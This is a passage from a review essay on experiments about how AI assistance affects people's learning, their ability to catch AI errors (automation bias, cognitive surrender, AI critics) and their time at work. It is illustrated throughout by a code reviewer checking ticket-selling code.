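| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group / control group | Skipped: AI / control | Solved, of those attempted: AI / control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 307 | 57% / 73% | 20% / 11% | 71% / 82% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% | 79% / 83% |
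| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% | 83% / 90% |

The first experiment has a selection problem. Liu and colleagues excluded a few people who failed an attention check and anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Someone with the chatbot could solve three without knowing any fractions. As a result, the analysis left out 41 of the 163 people in the control group (25 per cent) but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group (3 per cent). If the excluded people had been kept in and had solved none of the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55 per cent. That assumption is extreme, but it means the exclusions alone could have produced the whole gap.

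Liu and colleagues fixed the problem in their second experiment, which had 667 participants. They screened people with three easy problems before anyone saw the chatbot, and excluded about 12 per cent of each group. They also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which disappeared when the chatbot did. The gap in problems solved shrank from 16 points to 6 (about a fifth of a standard deviation) but remained statistically significant (*p* = 0.020). The difference in skipping was not significant (*p* = 0.239).

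Nobody knows whether a loss of skill on fractions carries over to reviewing, but a drop of even six points in reviewing would matter. In the earlier model, a drop from 60 to 54 per cent at first reading would cut the reviewer's total from 64 to just under 59 per cent, which is lower than the 60 per cent she would reach if she kept her skill but had no later realisations.

The third experiment is closer to a reviewer's work. Its 201 participants read pairs of short texts that disagreed and chose how the author of one would respond to the other. In one practice question, the right answer was that a claim about early maize farming rested on evidence with several other possible explanations. After five questions with or without the chatbot, everyone answered three alone. The AI group solved fewer and skipped more, and both differences were significant. (Answers given in under five seconds counted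 as skips.)

In every experiment, the AI group also did worse on the problems they attempted, so skipping does not explain the whole loss. But the results only roughly separate inability from unwillingness, because people who skipped a problem might have failed it anyway.

### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61 per cent who had mainly asked for answers solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76 per cent, about the same as the control group's 77 per cent. These results suggest but do not establish that asking for answers harms later performance and asking for hints does not.

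That doesn't follow, because the groups may have differed from the start. The people who never used the chatbot solved 89 per cent of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Both groups had done all the fractions themselves, so those who ignored the chatbot were probably better at the task, or keener, to begin with. Those who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less keen. The groups had done about equally well on the three screening problems, but those were too easy to show who would cope with harder ones.

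A fair test would vary the kind of help at random, and *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024) reports something close to that. Students who practised with ordinary GPT-4 did 17 per cent worse after losing access than students who had never had it. A tutoring version with safeguards largely avoided the loss. According to Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, the students were in high-school mathematics classes in Turkey, and the safeguarded version gave them teacher-designed hints instead of solutions. This is better evidence that direct answers do harm than people's reports of their own use.

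### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested skills that a code reviewer needs. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. Such programs can have faults like the double sale, which appears only when two purchases overlap. None of the programmers had used Trio before. Half had a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

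The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations (*p* = 0.010). The paper reports this as 17 per cent, but 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15 per cent. The AI group wasn't significantly faster either. The group without AI learned more even though four of its 26 programmers ran out of time on the second task, which everyone with AI finished.

The quiz tested whether people could read code, find faults in it and explain the ideas behind the library. The gap between programmers with and without AI was largest on finding faults, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison. During the tasks, the median programmer ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people learn to find faults by making them. If they are right, people whose assistant writes clean code miss mistakes that would have taught them what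 to look for.

Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 | 65% |
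| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The groups had only two to seven people, who chose their own methods, so these results are too weak a basis for a training programme. Still, the top row doesn't fit the advice to work alone first, because those two programmers let the AI write the code and only then tried to understand it. The people in the bottom row used the assistant to find bugs, took the longest and scored lowest, perhaps because they were already struggling.

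The experiment lasted about an hour. Participants received a flat fee, were told to work fast, and didn't need Trio for a job. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, since agents leave people less to do than a chatbot does. In their early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the people told to work without AI used it anyway, so they changed recruitment platform and checked the recordings. Other online experiments may have the same problem, including the one by Liu and colleagues, who only asked people not to use AI.

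### Twelve weeks of chess

In *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied learning over a much longer period. They randomly assigned more than 200 chess club members to two versions of a training program. Both versions alerted players when a position had a best move worth looking for, and told them afterwards whether they had found it. The second also had a button that revealed the best move. After 12 weeks, players without the button had improved by 64 per cent and players with it by 30 per cent.

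Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, reports that both groups improved more at chess than students who had no access to the program, so the button did not make people worse. The study mainly compares two kinds of help, one that points to a problem and one that also solves it. Its only comparison between AI and no AI is with the students who had no access, and they were not randomly assigned. A reviewer's equivalent of the alert would be a tool that marks a line of the seat-selling code as worth another look without saying why.

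INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* reports that chess players requested AI help about five times per game in the first week and 11 times in the last, even though they knew they were using it too much. The losses in learning came from requests on positions that were hard but within the player's reach. Players who had spent more hours a week on chess before the study lost less, but stronger players lost no less than beginners. A firm therefore shouldn't assume that its best engineers will limit their own use of an assistant.

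Players with the button also completed 24 per cent fewer training games, and many said that using it made training less rewarding. If improvement were proportional to games played, 24 per cent fewer games would have reduced the gain from 64 per cent to about 49 per cent. The actual gain was 30 per cent, so the players apparently also learned less from each game. Tests weeks after the training ended still showed a difference, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

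### Logic puzzles

Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, tracked skill before, during and after access to help, though all within about an hour. Their 132 participants worked out the order of six objects from clues. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then with or without optional help for 20 minutes, then alone again for about eight minutes. The help came from a simulated AI that was always right and revealed the position of one object or three, depending on the group.

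People who asked for help on more than 40 per cent of the puzzles did worse afterwards than people who had started at a similar level but never asked for help. They placed an average of 4.15 objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle, compared with 78. Light users did no worse than similar non-users. But Wu and colleagues matched people only on their first-phase performance, so heavy users may also have differed in patience or interest.

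The random comparison gives a weaker result. People with access to one-object help finished with fewer correct placements per minute than people without access, but the evidence was weak (*p* = 0.08). People with access to three-object help did not differ significantly from those without. If help harmed learning simply by replacing effort, three-object help should have done more harm. Wu and colleagues suspect that one-object help interrupted people's reasoning without making the puzzle much easier.

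*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a follow-up with 124 people, varied the price of help instead. Afterwards, accuracy was about the same whether people had been offered cheap help, expensive help or none, but those offered cheap help took 112 seconds per puzzle, against 92 for those offered none. The equivalent in reviewing would be that reviewers check more slowly but miss no more flaws, which is a problem only if the firm doesn't allow the extra time.

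### When people did better afterwards

Contractor and Reyes found that students did better, not worse, on unaided work after being allowed to use AI. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half were allowed to use AI, and two-thirds of those did. Everyone then took a test without it. Students who had been allowed AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56 per cent. In a surprise unaided test a week later, they were still 5.1 points ahead. Their new essays, also written without AI, were clearer and more relevant to the question.

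Some of the first gain may be due to cheating, which was 12.6 points more common among students who had been allowed AI. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating accounts for at most about a third of the gain. The rest plausibly came from how students worked with AI. Those with AI spent the same total time on the task as those without, but less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. They most often asked the AI for an explanation. The test then asked about facts and concepts, which a good explanation can teach, whereas doing fractions quickly takes practice.

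Students who mostly had the AI explain things kept more of their advantage than students who mostly had it write for them. Students chose how to use the AI, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints. But even the students who mostly had it write for them did not score below the students without AI on either test.

Other researchers have found gains too. Contractor and Reyes cite one experiment in which people who had used AI were better at writing cover letters a day later, and another in which they were better at modifying code a week later. They also compared their own results with 22 estimates from 13 randomised experiments, and the overall average was a gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Learners tended to do worse where the AI could do the practice for them and better where it acted as a coach. However, *ChatGPT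 acts as a cognitive crutch that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by André Barcaui in which students who studied with ChatGPT remembered less of the material weeks later.

The engineer could benefit as the undergraduates did. If she asked an assistant to explain how overlapping purchases can go wrong, she might think of a second customer sooner when she reviewed the next change.

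### Explaining the losses

When people did worse, it may have been because they practised less, lost motivation, found unaided work worse by contrast with the help they had just lost, or had less time to incubate ideas.

Less practice among the people who used AI would explain most of the evidence. In both fraction experiments, the first of the three final problems was an exact repeat of an earlier one, so the control group had already tried to solve it unaided. The programmers with AI had fewer errors to fix, and the chess players with the button played fewer games. Practice is a less convincing explanation for the reading experiment, since people rarely become much better readers in five questions. Most participants in the other studies were also learning something new. None of the experiments tested whether skilled reviewers lost a skill they already had. Studies of colonoscopy doctors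 come closer to answering that question.

Lower motivation would explain the skipping. Glessmer (2026) objects that people on a flat fee had little reason to try, especially after being encouraged to use AI and then suddenly losing it. The flat fee cannot explain the gap by itself, because the control group had one too. But it meant that participants lost no money by skipping, whereas a reviewer who skips a problem will have to deal with two angry customers and one seat. However, a reviewer under time pressure can also approve the change without anyone knowing that she gave up, which is worse than openly skipping it. The logic-puzzle follow-up gives some evidence against lost motivation, because people who had stopped caring would probably have hurried, but those offered cheap help slowed down.

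Liu and colleagues favour a version of the contrast explanation. They suggest that after an assistant has finished several problems in seconds, doing one by hand feels like more effort than it used to. They also suggest that people who never struggle don't find out what they are capable of. Their experiments cannot separate either idea from lost practice or motivation. Removing the control group's sidebar made the change on the screen similar for both groups, but only one group lost a source of answers. The final problems also came straight after the loss, as did the Trio quiz, so the effect in either study might have worn off within the hour. In the chess study the gap was still there weeks later, so a brief reaction of this kind cannot be the whole explanation, but that study cannot fully separate practice from motivation either.

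Lost incubation time is unlikely to explain the results of the short experiments. The fraction, reading, Trio and puzzle studies did not give the control group longer breaks than the AI group, and they left little time to set a problem aside and come back to it. Incubation could plausibly have played a part only in the chess study. Over its 12 weeks, a player could go over a difficult position on the bus home, but a player who had pressed the button had nothing left to work out. She would still have had time for incubation, but no unsolved problem to think about. The published accounts also do not say when players thought about chess.

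A few changes to the fraction experiment would separate the other three explanations. An extra group could read worked solutions instead of using a chatbot. If they did as badly as the chatbot users, lack of practice would be enough to explain the loss. Testing half of each group the next day would show whether the contrast wears off, and paying half of each group for correct answers would show how much of the loss is due to motivation.

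## Experiments on people checking faulty AI output

A reviewer with enough time and skill can still approve a bad change because an AI tool rated it safe. Experiments on this problem typically give people a wrong AI answer and count how many reject it. In several, many people accepted the wrong answer even though they had no time limit. This suggests that reviewers miss such errors for reasons other than a lack of incubation time.

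### Wrong answers and misleading silence

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard names for the two forms of automation bias. Trusting a bug-finder that reports nothing over a customer's complaint is an *omission error*, and accepting wrong output without evaluating it is a *commission error*. The engineer would make a commission error if the assistant's summary stated that the code reserves the seat before taking the payment, and she approved the change even though the code open in front of her showed the opposite.

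A reviewer who misses a flaw in code after seeing an AI's verdict can look hasty, ignorant or lazy. Taking the verdict away tests whether it caused the miss. If she then finds the flaw in the same code in the same time, the verdict was the cause; if she still misses it, she lacked time, skill or motivation. A convincing experiment therefore needs a comparison group that works without the AI's answer or gets the same answer from another source. People also miss things when their minds wander while monitoring an agent, but that is a lapse of attention.

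The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people choosing between job candidates showed little bias on their own, but followed severely biased AI recommendations about 90 per cent of the time.

For *EduPanel* (2026), researchers planted false positives and false negatives in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, then asked experts to check the assessments. The experts caught 51 per cent of the false positives and 40 per cent of the false negatives, and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct outputs. Omissions may be harder to question than statements, or they may just be harder to notice.

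### Figures from company reports

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, a preprint that a journal published in 2026, had 2,784 people check ten figures against tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The figures supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them. They varied three things at random:

- Some people had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one, while others only had to reject it.
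- The first three figures were either all right or all wrong.
- Half the people could win a bonus of £0.75 for being among the most accurate tenth.

The results cover the last seven figures, four of them wrong. Neither the bonus nor the early run of right or wrong figures made a meaningful difference. People who had to type in corrections accepted more of the wrong figures, which Beck and colleagues present as a warning about effort. But these people also rejected fewer of the right figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, against 66 per cent without the requirement). The extra work made people less likely to object but no worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. If the engineer's firm made her propose a fix for every flaw she reported, she might also become less likely to report flaws, which would be a problem only if missed flaws did more harm than false alarms.

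The kind of error mattered much more. People caught 82 per cent of figures with mistyped digits and 77 per cent of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31 per cent of those that broke the rules for a valid answer, although the rules were at the bottom of every screen. These errors are the closest to subtle flaws, because the number is in the table and only someone who understands the rule can see that it is the wrong one.

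Some participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. The sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. But researchers can't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may have done better for other reasons, such as reading more carefully.

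Time on the task had almost no simple correlation with accuracy across participants. In a fuller analysis that grouped people by time spent, the slower ones were more accurate and accepted fewer wrong figures, but they also raised more false alarms. The researchers did not vary time, so the slower people may just have been more conscientious. A break might help someone notice a swapped digit, but it would not teach them the rules on emissions. Everyone saw the AI's figure, so the experiment did not measure how many errors people would have missed without it, and some of the misses may not be automation bias.

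### A mark from a colleague or a computer

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, isolated the effect of trust in the source by attributing the same mistaken mark to either a colleague or an AI system. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, a list of which answers were right, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. For some teachers, the list showed four right answers, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For others, it showed one right answer, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The teachers then gave their own mark.

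| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "colleague" | Average distance from the fair mark, "AI" |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Too lenient | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

Teachers left more of the error uncorrected when a harsh mark was labelled as coming from an AI. Goulas and colleagues put the difference at 22 per cent after adjusting for the teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted averages in their table differ by 14 per cent. The label made no significant difference for lenient marks.

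The label was not the main problem, however, because much of the error remained even when the suggestion was attributed to a colleague. Leaving the suggested 5 unchanged would put a teacher 3 points from the fair mark. With a colleague's suggestion, nearly half of that error remained on average when the suggestion was harsh, and nearly two-thirds when it was lenient. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may reflect the teachers' own ideas about marking.

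In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Rigissa Megalokonomou explains why harshness might matter: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The paper's statistical analysis attributes most of the label's effect to teachers' views of the grader's ability. But teachers answered the questions about ability after marking, and they rated the colleague as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

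Neither lack of time nor lack of skill can explain these results, since a teacher only had to count the right answers. A break might weaken the influence of the suggested mark of 5, much as a fixation fades, but the teacher would return to a screen that still showed it. Hiding the suggestion until she had given her own mark would be simpler and more reliable.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

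A reviewer who doesn't find the flaw can still help by admitting that she isn't sure and passing the change to someone else. AI advice seems to make people less willing to do this. In five experiments with a total of 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose details that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question. In some versions, they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

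| Experiment | AI advice | Declined, no money at stake: without AI / with AI | Declined, money at stake: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b | On request, recorded | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2 | On request, recorded | 17% / 1% | 21% / 2% |
| 3 | On request, recorded | 32% / 2% | 41% / 8% |
| 4 | Shown automatically | 35% / 1% | 39% / 7% |

With no money at stake, people with AI gave the right answer 9 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people without it. The second experiment measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 76 with AI and 30 without. Some people must have abandoned a right answer, or one they could have reached, for the AI's wrong one.

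Answering was sensible given their mistaken trust in the AI. With 10 cents to win or lose, answering pays whenever the answer is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. People with AI and money at stake had an average confidence of about 74, which implies an expected gain of nearly 5 cents per answer. They were actually right 17 per cent of the time, which implies an expected loss of between 6 and 7 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested AI that is usually right, where answering more often could be an improvement.

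More time would have helped only those who might eventually have remembered the film. But the result is relevant to incubation because, according to several theories, incubation requires an open question, and someone who accepts the AI's answer no longer has one, unlike someone who declines to answer. If the same thing happens in code review, a confident summary could stop the engineer from thinking about the seat-selling code on her walk even if she never touches her phone. The experiments ended too soon to show whether this happens.

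### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own thinking. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but still judge the result. Their three experiments, with 1,372 participants, used questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

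In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions, and two-thirds of these people could consult a chatbot. They were not told that it gave the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong one to others. People without the chatbot answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly. People with access to it scored 71 per cent when its answer was right and 32 per cent when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the questions, and when they did so and its answer was wrong, they followed it 80 per cent of the time.

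The chatbot still helped on balance. If it were wrong on half the questions, people who had it would average 51 per cent, five points more than those without it. On these figures, people would be no worse off with a chatbot that was right only 36 per cent of the time, provided they used it in the same way. That is somewhat reassuring for someone who wants answers, but not for a reviewer, whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

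In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42 per cent of the wrong advice they asked for, compared with 20 per cent in the control group. Because the same participants received both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Feedback may have mattered more, because it let people discover how often the chatbot was wrong. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus without feedback had no effect, though it was also small and hard to win.

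### Reviewing against the clock

Shaw and Nave's second experiment directly tested the effect of a time limit. About half of its 485 participants had 30 seconds per question, and the rest had no time limit. Everyone answered one question without the chatbot for comparison. The middle two rows below cover participants who consulted the chatbot at least twice.

| | No time limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
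| Right answers without AI | 47% | 33% |
| Right answers when the AI was right | 80% | 71% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 20% | 12% |
| Wrong advice followed, once consulted | 75% | 72% |

The time limit lowered accuracy in every condition, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. But people with unlimited time followed wrong advice about as often as people under the limit. This is the most direct evidence here that lack of time is not the main cause of surrender.

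People given more time may not use it to think, but Bilancini, Boncinelli and Celadin (2024), in *Manipulating response times in the cognitive reflection test*, found that a forced delay made people deliberate more on questions of this kind, which they answered without AI. But longer deliberation need not produce better answers. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, offered students in Nairobi very large rewards on four tasks that trigger well-known errors, including being swayed by an arbitrary number. The students took 40 per cent longer but did little or no better. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people took longest over the most persuasive AI explanations, with no gain in overall accuracy.

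Rosbach and colleagues studied time pressure in professionals. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images in each round had a time limit. The AI's help made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7 per cent of the assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. (An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25 per cent, a threshold that matters for genetic testing.)

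The time limit made the estimates in these reversals less accurate, but it did not make reversals more frequent. Experts also relied more on the AI when they had less time, and those with more professional experience relied on it less. The 7 per cent may overstate the harm, because some experts would have changed their minds anyway, and no group repeated the task without AI to show how many.

Deadlines can also lead people to skip checking altogether. In *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), two teams designing research to a deadline said afterwards that they had pressed on instead of ensuring the quality of their work. One had turned the AI off while designing its experiment, the stage where a mistake could not be undone. Removing this pressure would probably help reviewers, but it would do so by giving them more time to examine the output.

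### When checking does not seem worth it

A reviewer may accept an error because checking costs effort and she trusts the source. Suppose she thinks the output has a chance *p* of being flawed, that a careful check would find a flaw with chance *d*, and that a missed flaw would cost *L*. If the check costs *c*, it is worth making when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

In an invented example, a double sale costs the theatre £1,000. A careful check costs £10 of the engineer's time and finds half of the flaws that cause double sales. If she thinks 1 per cent of changes contain such a flaw, she will value the check at £5 and skip it. But if the true figure is 5 per cent, the check is worth £25 and she should make it.

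An unfilled walk does little to change this. She may have more energy afterwards, which lowers *c* a little, but her estimate of *p* stays the same until she learns how often the assistant is wrong. Her firm could show her a running count of the flaws others found in changes she had approved. It could also lower *c*, for example by having the assistant write a test with two simultaneous customers that she can run in a minute.

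Evidence that looks like a completed check can make matters worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians resisted 92 per cent of wrong AI answers when no cited source seemed to support them, but only 35 per cent when one did. A pause would not have told them that the answer was wrong. (The answers with support may also have been more plausible to begin with.)

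People can also fail at oversight by trusting AI too little, for example by ignoring a correct warning. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average.

### When AI help improves human judgement

Most of these experiments use output with far more planted errors than a good system would make. In ordinary use the gains can outweigh the harm, as they did for the physicians, whose accuracy rose from 71 to 83 per cent with the model's help. A supporting citation also made them more likely to replace a wrong answer with a correct one (77 per cent, against 34 per cent without a citation).

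*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. In 12 of those 120, the pathologist adopted the AI's error and made a worse diagnosis as a result. That is 0.2 per cent of all readings, which is the relevant figure for a hospital deciding whether to buy the system. For anyone relying on pathologists to catch the AI's mistakes, the pathologists' 10 per cent failure rate when the AI was wrong is more relevant.

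People can become more accurate with AI help without getting better at catching the AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people questions on which an AI model had low confidence, along with its two most likely answers and short explanations. Human accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 per cent, just above the AI's own 37.7. Accuracy rose 17 points where the AI was right but a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong, which suggests that people had mostly learned to agree with it. The model was GPT-5-mini, which is well behind the current best. A stronger model would leave fewer errors to catch, though they might be harder to spot.

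### AI that looks for flaws

An AI critic might help oversight more than an AI that supplies answers, because it directs the reviewer's attention to possible problems. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms.

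AI critics also find problems that human reviewers overlook. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. One expert said that only an AI reviewer had questioned a contradiction in how a device was sealed. Another AI review pointed out a physiologically impossible heart rate. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), critiques of experiment designs from an AI system that simulated the participants scored higher for importance and validity than critiques from real pilot participants. However, the raters were four of the paper's own authors, and AI critiques without the simulation scored no better than the human ones.

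These three studies score the critiques and not the people who read them. What a critic adds to a human check depends on how the reviewer responds to its silence. If the tool finds a share *t* of the flaws and she acts on every correct warning, and if she finds a share *r* of the remaining flaws by herself, then:

share of flaws caught = *t* + (1 − *t*)*r*

The reviewer in the earlier model finds 60 per cent of flaws at first reading, and 64 per cent once her later realisations count. With a tool as good as Litvak's best (*t* = 0.71), she and the tool together catch 88 per cent if she reads as carefully as before and the tool's misses are no harder for her to find than other flaws. If she reads less carefully because the tool has flagged nothing, and *r* falls to 0.30, they catch 80 per cent. That loss of eight points is an omission effect. It is twice what she gained from later realisations,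 but 80 per cent is still well above the 64 per cent she catches alone. With a tool as weak as Litvak's worst, the same less careful reviewer and the tool catch only 51 per cent, which is less than she would catch by reading carefully without it.

The average also doesn't show which flaws get through. The double sale is a well-known kind of bug, so a good tool would probably flag it. The tool would be less likely to catch code that fails to hold back two seats for wheelchair users, if the theatre has always done this but never written it down. A person who knows the theatre might think of that on a walk.

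False alarms from AI critics use up the human attention that the critics are meant to save. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes AI evaluators meant to flag bad replies from an education company's chatbots for human analysts. At first, only 0.6 per cent of the flags were correct. The team then softened the criteria, chose a suitable model for each evaluator, and raised a flag only when repeated runs all agreed. These changes raised the share of correct flags to 49 per cent, and the evaluators still caught every severe case in a test set. But the test set contained only unmistakable failures, so it could not show how many subtle ones the stricter system misses.

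An AI critic that makes mistakes can still be better than random selection at finding errors for people to check. *ACT as Human* (2025) used AI critics to pick out image labels that were likely to be wrong, so that people could recheck those first. On a set of about 50,000 images, the best critic sent people 2,692 labels that turned out to be correct, compared with 4,866 for random selection. Someone still had to check each of these false alarms, and a reviewer who handles thousands of them may start to dismiss real errors too.

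## Workplace studies and surveys

Some people now fill pauses at work with AI, but nobody has measured how much unfilled time they have lost or whether they miss more errors as a result. The best description of the change comes from a single American company. Larger datasets suggest that working days have become fuller, but they record pauses poorly, and many other things besides AI changed over the same years.

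### Prompts at lunch

Ranganathan and Ye (2026), in *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, describe an eight-month study of a US technology company with about 200 employees. From April to December 2025, they observed the office two days a week, followed internal messages and held more than 40 interviews. The company paid for AI subscriptions but did not require anyone to use them.

Many employees sent prompts during lunch, in meetings or while waiting for a file to load. Some sent one last prompt before leaving their desks so the AI could work while they were away. Typing a line to an AI felt more like chatting than working, and some people realised only later that their breaks no longer refreshed them. Employees also kept several tasks going at once, for example by writing code while an AI wrote another version.

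This supports the claim that assistants take up unfilled time. But Ye told Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, that people also sent prompts in the evening "when an idea came to mind". These people had evidently had an idea without the assistant's help, and then used the assistant to act on it. The engineer could do the same on her walk by asking an agent to test what happens when two customers buy the same seat. An assistant that takes up some of her unfilled time might also make the rest more useful.

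The company's engineers also had more to review, because product managers and designers had started writing code with AI. Engineers spent more time correcting that code, coaching the people who wrote it and finishing their incomplete changes. If the engineers had started to miss more flaws, the cause could have been the heavier workload, the lost pauses or the unfamiliar code.

Ranganathan and Ye did not count missed flaws. They call the research "in-progress" and had no comparison company without AI. Employees who choose to use AI at lunch may be unusually keen on their work, and people's memories of how they spent their breaks before AI may be unreliable. The study shows that assistants can fill pauses, but not how often this happens or how many minutes of a break it takes up.

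They suggest, among other remedies, a pause before a major decision, in which someone has to give a counterargument and link the decision to the organisation's goals. A reviewer would spend this pause examining the change rather than taking time away from it.

### Work logs and time diaries

ActivTrak (2026), which sells employee-monitoring software, analysed computer logs from 163,638 employees at 1,111 organisations. Between 2023 and 2025, the average workday shrank by nine minutes, to 8 hours 44 minutes, while the time the software counted as productive grew by 19 minutes, to 6 hours 36 minutes. The rest of the workday therefore fell by 28 minutes, to just over two hours. That remainder includes lunch, private browsing and possibly conversations away from the computer, so only some of it was unfilled time.

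Those averages cover both AI users and non-users. ActivTrak's *AI Is Accelerating Work, Not Replacing It* (2026) reports that AI users' focused time fell by 9 per cent, or 23 minutes a day, while non-users' focused time hardly changed. If reviewers lost focused time in the same way, they would probably catch fewer flaws on first reading. However, focused time is different from unfilled time, so these figures don't show whether unfilled time also fell.

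Other figures in the same data are more encouraging. The share of employees ActivTrak classed as at risk of burnout fell to 5 per cent, and AI users had 9 per cent more days with a healthy workload than non-users. AI use also averaged only 0.8 per cent of working time in 2025, or about four minutes a day, and 57 per cent of users spent less than 1 per cent of their hours in AI tools. These figures may leave out AI features inside other software and agents that run in the background, and use has probably grown since. Even so, most of these employees were far from using AI constantly.

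ActivTrak also compared 10,584 people in the 180 days before and after they started using AI. Their time in email rose by 104 per cent and their time in chat and messaging by 145 per cent. But people may start using AI because they have become busier, or when they change jobs or projects.

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, a randomised experiment by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, avoids that problem and found the opposite for email. It followed 6,000 workers for six months and gave half of them an AI tool built into their email, document and meeting software. Those who used the tool spent three hours less on email each week, a drop of 25 per cent. Averaged over everyone offered the tool, including people who never used it, the saving was 1.4 hours. Activities that required coordination with colleagues changed much less. The experiment shows that AI can also free time, although workers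 may have spent the saved hours on other work.

Time diaries come closer to measuring rest. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used a US survey in which people list everything they did the previous day. Their main sample had about 124,000 respondents from 2004 to 2023 and left out the technology sector. They estimated how exposed each occupation was to AI by comparing descriptions of its tasks with the text of AI patents.

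After ChatGPT came out in late 2022, working hours rose more in occupations more exposed to AI. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure was associated with 3.75 extra hours of work a week. People in exposed occupations also had less leisure, mainly because they spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling, rather than less time on screens. Relaxing is probably the time-diary category closest to unfilled time, so this is the pattern we would expect if AI assistance erodes incubation time.

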